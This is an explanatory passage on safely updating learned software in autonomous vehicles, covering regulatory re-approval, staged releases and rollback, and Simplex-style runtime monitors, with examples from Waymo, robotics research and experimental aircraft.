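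### Does re-approval delay fixes or catch bad ones?

Supporters of strict re-approval can point out that an update may introduce regressions even when it repairs the fault that prompted it. An outside assessor is less exposed to commercial pressure and may question assumptions the developers share. Critics reply that vehicles with a known fault stay on the road while the assessor works. Slow approval can also lead developers to combine many changes in one application, which makes the release harder to assess.

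Both effects can be expressed in incidents:

incidents added by the delay = incidents per month from the known fault × months of review

incidents prevented by the review = chance that the update has a new fault × chance that reviewers find it × incidents that the new fault would cause

Suppose a known fault causes two incidents a month and reviewing the update that fixes it takes three months, so the delay adds six incidents. Suppose also that one update in ten contains a new fault that would cause 20 incidents before the company withdrew it, and that reviewers find half of these faults. The review prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 incident on average, so it does more harm than good. If the known fault causes only two incidents a year, the same delay adds half an incident and the review is worthwhile. Both conclusions assume that all the incidents are equally serious.

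The calculation also assumes that the vehicles keep operating as before during the review. If the company can keep them away from the hazard, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving after the construction-zone incidents, the delay reduces service and costs money but adds few incidents. Strict re-approval is therefore easier to defend when such a temporary restriction is available than when the fault can appear on any street, unless the authority is willing to stop the whole fleet.

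The Netherlands proposed a different compromise to the UN's AI group in October 2026. Authorities would audit how a manufacturer manages its data, models, testing and changes, so model updates would not need re-approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would make frequent updates much easier, but a sound process can still produce a bad release. Waymo had an elaborate internal process in 2025, and it missed the school-bus fault. An outside assessor might have missed the fault too, by not testing how the vehicles responded to a stopped school bus.

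Other members of the group have asked for more attention to the risks of updating. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Canada wanted the group's list of risks to include regression and catastrophic forgetting, and the UK wanted to add ineffective change management. Japan has raised a related concern about systems in which one model performs the whole driving task. The causes of an accident are harder to trace in such a system, and its developers would also find it harder to show an authority that an update affects only one function.

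Reviewing changes less before release requires detecting problems better afterwards. The European Commission tested simple warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a study of human driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. These scores support using such measures to monitor a fleet, but they do not show how quickly a bad update to an automated car would be detected.

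The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental organisation, recommends mandatory reporting of safety-relevant incidents, along with the distances driven and the driving conditions. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) also recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising their test scenarios. Otherwise, manufacturers may tune their systems to known tests. Frequent re-approval makes this more likely, because each application lets the developer learn more about what the assessor checks.

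An authority could reasonably combine the approaches. A narrow recalibration could follow a pre-approved plan. An urgent repair that only makes the vehicle more cautious could have a fast review before release and a fuller one afterwards, but even this kind of repair needs care because a car that stops more often can cause rear-end collisions or block an ambulance. A retrained network that affects most encounters in traffic would still need a full assessment. To judge whether the reviews justify the delay, the authority could record how many new faults its assessors find and how many incidents the old faults cause while developers wait for approval.

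## Releasing the update and limiting the harm if it is wrong

Testing and approval can miss a fault, as they did with Waymo's school-bus error. Developers therefore release an update in stages, so that a remaining fault affects a few vehicles before it can affect them all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical order: tests on stored scenarios and in simulation, a silent run alongside the current version, a small live trial, and full release only after engineers have tested monitoring and rollback. Developers can also add a second system that overrides the updated software while the vehicle drives.

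### The readiness decision

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of review for a release at Waymo. Each of the company's twelve readiness criteria has an owner, who reports on the release. A committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax a target once a release has missed it.

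The board decides how to release the software as well as whether to release it. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, set a rollout schedule for each city, and cap the fleet's mileage. A cap limits the harm from faults that nobody has found. If such a fault causes one injury per million miles, a cap of 200,000 miles keeps expected injuries to 0.2.

No formula combines the twelve criteria, and no criterion formally outranks the others, although Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has sometimes blocked a whole deployment. This leaves room for judgment about unusual risks, but outsiders cannot easily check that judgment because the paper gives no numerical targets. Other companies also find this judgment difficult. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several developers, found that deciding whether the evidence justifies a release is a more basic problem than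 producing more evidence, and its participants reported no generally effective solution.

### The silent run

In a silent run, often called shadow mode, the new version receives live sensor data and logs what it would do while the current version drives. Engineers then examine the cases where the two versions' decisions differ. Unlike a replay of old recordings, a silent run tests the software on the vehicle's own computer, with real delays and in current conditions.

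In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured what a silent run adds to isolated tests. They upgraded a simulated robot arm's grasping, aligning and placing skills, and planted faults in some of the upgrades. Of the regressions detected, isolated tests found 60 per cent and the silent run found the other 40 per cent. The isolated tests missed every case of unstable retrying, which appeared only with the timing of a running system. These shares depend on the faults the researchers planted, so they may be quite different for a real robot.

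A silent run, like a recording, shows the new version's first wrong decision but not what would happen next, because the current version still controls the car. Engineers need a closed-loop simulation or a live trial to see the consequences.

### How much a small group can reveal

In a live trial, often called a canary release, the new version drives a small share of the fleet. Suppose the old version brakes hard once per 1,000 miles, and the developers want to know whether the update has doubled that rate. Over 20,000 miles, they would expect 20 events if nothing had changed and 40 if the rate had doubled. They decide in advance to stop the release at 29 events or more. If the events are independent, the Poisson distribution, which describes such counts, gives the chance of each mistake:

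- An unchanged version reaches 29 events, and the developers stop it needlessly, 3.4 per cent of the time.
- A version with a doubled rate stays below 29, and the developers let it through, 2.9 per cent of the time.

If the fleet drives 2 million miles a week and 2 per cent of it has the new version, the trial takes half a week. The developers still need about 20 expected events to make the same comparison for rarer events, so an event half as common requires twice the distance. The rates in the table are hypothetical.

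| Event | Rate with the old version | Distance needed to reveal a doubling | Time for 2 per cent of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 1 per 1,000 miles | 20,000 miles | Half a week |
| Minor collision | 1 per 100,000 miles | 2 million miles | 50 weeks |
| Serious injury | 1 per 5 million miles | 100 million miles | 48 years |

A version that doubled the rate of serious injuries would have a more than 99 per cent chance of completing the 20,000-mile trial without causing one. The school-bus fault would also have been hard to find this way. At the rate Waymo's cars received related citations, a group of cars driving 40,000 miles a week would have had an 11 per cent chance of a citation in four weeks. Reviewing every encounter with a school bus would have been a better test.

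### Stopping criteria

Developers need to write the stopping criteria before the trial, while they have no results to defend. The criteria should set limits on how often common events can occur and list events that stop the release after a single occurrence, such as hitting a pedestrian or passing a school bus with its stop arm extended. They should also name someone with the authority to stop the release. Developers should also investigate a sharp fall in hard braking, because the car may be failing to detect pedestrians it should brake for.

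The developers can stop the trial as soon as it reaches a limit, but they should not widen the release early because the first results look good. The old version is expected to produce one hard-braking event per 1,000 miles. A version with double that rate still has a 41 per cent chance of recording no more than one event in its first 1,000 miles.

The comparison also has to be made under similar conditions. If the trial takes place in a rainy week and the old rate comes from a dry month, the rain might explain the extra braking. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing the trial vehicles at random and comparing them with the rest of the fleet in the same areas at the same time. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds that when conditions are changing, the new model may have learned from misleading data. It treats the length of the comparison and the size of the decline that triggers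 a rollback as settings to test by experiment, since fixed values may not suit every system.

### Wider release and rollback

If the trial succeeds, the developers extend the release in steps and keep the same stopping criteria. Each step can reveal rarer faults, but it also exposes more people to them.

Rollback returns vehicles to an earlier approved version. It needs preparation because one fleet may contain many combinations of hardware and software. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) notes that each combination needs its own tests, and cites a Jeep update that made vehicles lose drive power. In a laboratory experiment described in *An OpenSource CI/CD Pipeline for Variant-Rich Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025), researchers stored a separate rollback package for each of two vehicle variants. Both variants fetched the right package and returned to their earlier software.

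Rolling back to the old software does not always restore safe operation. Qin and colleagues disturbed their upgraded robot with sensor noise, delays and unfamiliar object positions, then triggered a rollback, which succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. Before activating each upgrade, they had checked that the robot could still recover if the upgrade failed. They estimate that without this check, the success rate would have been 58 per cent.

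Engineers also have to roll back interdependent parts together. Suppose developers lowered a braking threshold to compensate for a faulty network, as in the earlier example, and later repaired the network and restored the threshold in one update. If they then roll back only the rules, the repaired network runs with the lowered threshold, and the car brakes too late.

Rolling back an update restores the fault it repaired, so a temporary restriction, such as Waymo's limits on freeway driving, may be safer. A restriction can also take effect before engineers know which version is better. Waymo's field-safety staff can also suspend all or part of the service.

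### The Simplex architecture

Staged release limits how many vehicles a bad update reaches, while runtime assurance limits the harm in each vehicle by checking the learned software's actions and replacing dangerous ones. The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex's original purposes included testing complex new controllers and updating control software while a system was running.

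Simplex combines a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. At each step, the system works as follows:

1. The high-performance controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would leave the system.
3. If the safe controller could still prevent harm from there, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over.

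Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second and needs 18 metres to stop. It is 19 metres from a stationary obstacle, and the learned controller commands it to hold its speed. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, so the car would move 1.2 metres before the next check. That would leave 17.8 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the safe controller has to brake now.

If the car starts in a recoverable state and the monitor allows only actions that lead to another recoverable state, the car always remains recoverable. This holds however the learned controller chooses its actions, so retraining the controller does not invalidate it. Zheng and colleagues explain that the purpose is to restrict the learned controller's authority without having to verify the controller.

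The difficult part is calculating which states are recoverable. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), doing this during operation takes a lot of computation, while simpler limits calculated in advance make the safe controller take over more often than necessary.

### A monitor with its own perception

The braking example assumes that the monitor knows where the obstacle is. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that traditional monitors often make this assumption. If the monitor relies on the same network as the planner, both miss any pedestrian the network fails to detect.

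Perception Simplex gives the monitor its own obstacle detector, a geometric algorithm that works on lidar data and contains no neural network. Its designers proved that it detects any obstacle for which

height ≥ k × distance + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of 0.01 for k and 0.1 metres for b, the guarantee covers an object 25 cm tall only within 15 metres. A car that decelerates at 4 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 39 km/h, ignoring any delay, so the proof would also impose a speed limit.

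In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested this design in a driving simulator. They made the learned driver ignore a stationary obstacle by replaying its controls from an empty road. The car hit an obstacle in its own lane in all ten runs without the lidar monitor, but always stopped in time with it. However, the monitor also braked for obstacles in the next lane, and the car completed only one of ten routes past them.

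When the researchers then let the monitor use the learned driver's estimate of the lane boundaries, the car completed seven of the ten routes, still without a collision. They prove that using this estimate preserves the original guarantee against missed obstacles, provided that lane detection works and neither detector uses the other's output. If the monitor used an output that the learned obstacle detector also depends on, one fault could disable both.

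A monitor that uses the lane estimate gives less protection than a purely lidar-based one when lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Suppose each fault has a 50 per cent chance of affecting any component that uses the faulty output. By the paper's formulas, the chance of an unsafe decision is then 75 per cent without a monitor, 50 per cent with the purely lidar-based one, and 62.5 per cent with the one that also uses lane boundaries. In the tested car, both detectors belonged to one neural network, so retraining it could damage both at once, even though neither detector uses the other's output.

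### Waymo's validation layer

Unlike a classical Simplex monitor, Waymo's validation layer is "AI-based". Waymo calls it independent and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision. The limits can be exact, such as the maximum deceleration the tyres allow, even if a learned model judges whether a trajectory would exceed them.

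A learned monitor has the advantage that it can distinguish between kinds of objects. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency brake that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser cannot tell the two apart, and stopping for every object would make the car nearly unusable.

But the monitor may make the same mistake as the driving software. According to Waymo, the foundation model behind its driving software also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on these signals, it could miss a pedestrian who is missing from the model's description of the scene. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the results of actions, warns that shared data and internal representations can cause this kind of common failure. Waymo has not published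 enough detail to show how independent the layer is.

### Checking the monitor after retraining

Terrosi and colleagues found that retraining a network can weaken its monitor even when the monitor is unchanged. Monitors that examine the network itself need particular care. Some compare the network's internal values with those recorded earlier for familiar images. Retraining changes the values that the same images produce, so the monitor may raise constant false alarms or miss unfamiliar scenes. Others use the network's confidence, which retraining can raise without making the network more accurate.

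Developers should test the new network and the monitor together. In simulation, they can make the network miss pedestrians or misjudge distances and count how often the monitor prevents a crash. They should also count how often the monitor intervenes needlessly in ordinary driving, since braking too often creates its own hazards.

Neither retraining nor on-board learning should be able to alter certain parts of the system, including the safe controller, the monitor and its limits, the event recorder, and the means of restoring an earlier version. If the monitor were retuned automatically in response to complaints about needless braking, the same bias that loosens the rules could also weaken the protection against bad rules. Engineers can still improve these parts, but in a separate release with its own evidence.

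### Learning during operation

On-board learning is the hardest case because a change can affect the machine's next action before a review board has approved it or a small group of vehicles has tried it. Aviation authorities do not yet accept such learning in service, and EU machinery law restricts it. Where it is used, runtime assurance has to provide much of the protection that a release procedure would otherwise provide.

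*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) adds learning to Simplex. When the neural controller proposes an action from which the system could not recover, a safe controller takes over and runs the system while the network retrains. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes two sources of training examples. The network can learn from the safe controller's actions, or it can keep proposing its own, which are simulated but not carried out. The first option takes less computation because it needs no simulation.

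In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) tested a similar design on a real four-legged robot. A learned controller operates the robot while its state, such as its height and speed, stays within an inner zone. At the edge of that zone, a backup controller based on a physical model takes over and steers the robot back. The margin between the inner zone and the safety limits allows for delays in the computer and motors. The learned controller learns from its own experience and from the backup's corrections, and gives the corrections more weight when the robot is close to its limits.

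The robot was trained in simulation to walk at 0.6 metres per second and then had to walk indoors at 0.35 metres per second. A controller from an earlier method, trained only in simulation, did not keep it safe. With the new design, the robot stayed within its limits while it learned, and when people kicked it, pushed it sideways or dropped a load of about 1.8 kg on its back. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the robot could walk safely using the network with the backup switched off.

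In a separate simulation of rough, icy ground, the backup controller alone was also safe, but it took 56 seconds to finish the course, compared with 45 seconds for the full system, and used 23 per cent more energy. Learning therefore made the system faster and more energy-efficient, while the backup provided the safety guarantee.

That guarantee holds only if the difference between the physical model and the real robot stays within a known bound. Mao and colleagues add a mechanism that estimates and compensates for the difference, but a surface could still be more slippery than the design allows. The limits in the indoor test also concern the robot's own movements, which its sensors measure fairly directly, whereas a road vehicle has to recognise pedestrians before it can keep a safe distance from them.

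### Earlier experience in military and experimental aircraft

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework by US Navy researchers for camera systems that track aircraft on carrier decks and keep learning in service. It uses several networks and a manager that gives more influence to the answers that seem more trustworthy. Each network has a reserved set of weights and an active set that learns. The system can release an update internally by replacing the reserved weights with the learned ones, but only if the learned weights meet performance and safety standards. A person must also approve the replacement, unless the operator has switched that requirement off.

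The team tested the framework on images of rotated digits, not on ship decks. A network trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees correctly classified all digits turned by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent of those turned by 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining extended the range when the images changed slowly but made no significant difference when they changed quickly. New images in service have no labels, so the system cannot measure its accuracy and uses confidence instead. The two were correlated in the tests, but a network can be confident in a wrong answer. The planned components for predicting and certifying future performance still needed testing.

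In the 2000s, NASA tested a modified F-15 with a neural network that learned in flight and adjusted the flight controls. When engineers simulated a jammed control surface on the tail, learning generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but pilots tended to overcorrect in roll, causing an oscillation. The pilots could return to the conventional controls, which reduced the risk of an accident. In later trials on an F/A-18, NASA used simpler adaptive methods, which are easier to verify.

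The X-15 accident of 15 November 1967 shows how adaptation can fail when an aircraft is already in trouble. The rocket plane's controller adjusted its own gain, or how strongly it responded to an error, but it had no neural network and did not learn in the modern sense. After an electrical disturbance, the pilot, Michael Adams, let the aircraft turn away from its direction of flight, probably because he misread an instrument, and it went into a spin. It came out of the spin but began to oscillate in pitch. The oscillation prevented the controller from reducing its gain as the air became denser, and the high gain kept the oscillation going, which contributed to the final loss of control. The aircraft broke up, and Adams died.

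### When the safety envelope is wrong or has no way out

A safety envelope is the set of states within which a monitor allows the learned software to act. Keeping it fixed protects it from bad training data, but it can become wrong as conditions change. In the earlier example of worn tyres, a monitor that still used the old braking distance would brake nearly 4 metres too late. Engineers have to measure such changes and update the envelope offline.

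Like the protected limits in a rule base, the envelope depends on perception, which retraining can change. Independent lidar detection avoids this problem, but in the proof behind it, Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary. The guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away, but it does not cover a child who runs into the road.

Even correct perception does not help if every possible action is dangerous. Stopping is a reasonable fallback on a quiet street, but it can cause a crash on a freeway, and stopping on a railway crossing is worse. A drone with a failing battery above a crowd cannot safely stop. Better fallbacks usually need more perception. To pull over, for example, a car has to find a free space at the roadside, perhaps with the same network whose failure triggered the fallback.

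A monitor that acts before braking is necessary leaves the vehicle more options. In a second simulator, Bansal and colleagues had the monitor report obstacles that the learned software had missed to the planner, so that it could plan another route before the monitor had to brake. The car completed 29 of 39 runs this way. In the rest, it still needed the emergency stop, which is safe only where a vehicle can stand still. Before the release, developers therefore have to identify places where the vehicle has no safe fallback, and either keep it out of them or make sure that it enters only when it can get through.
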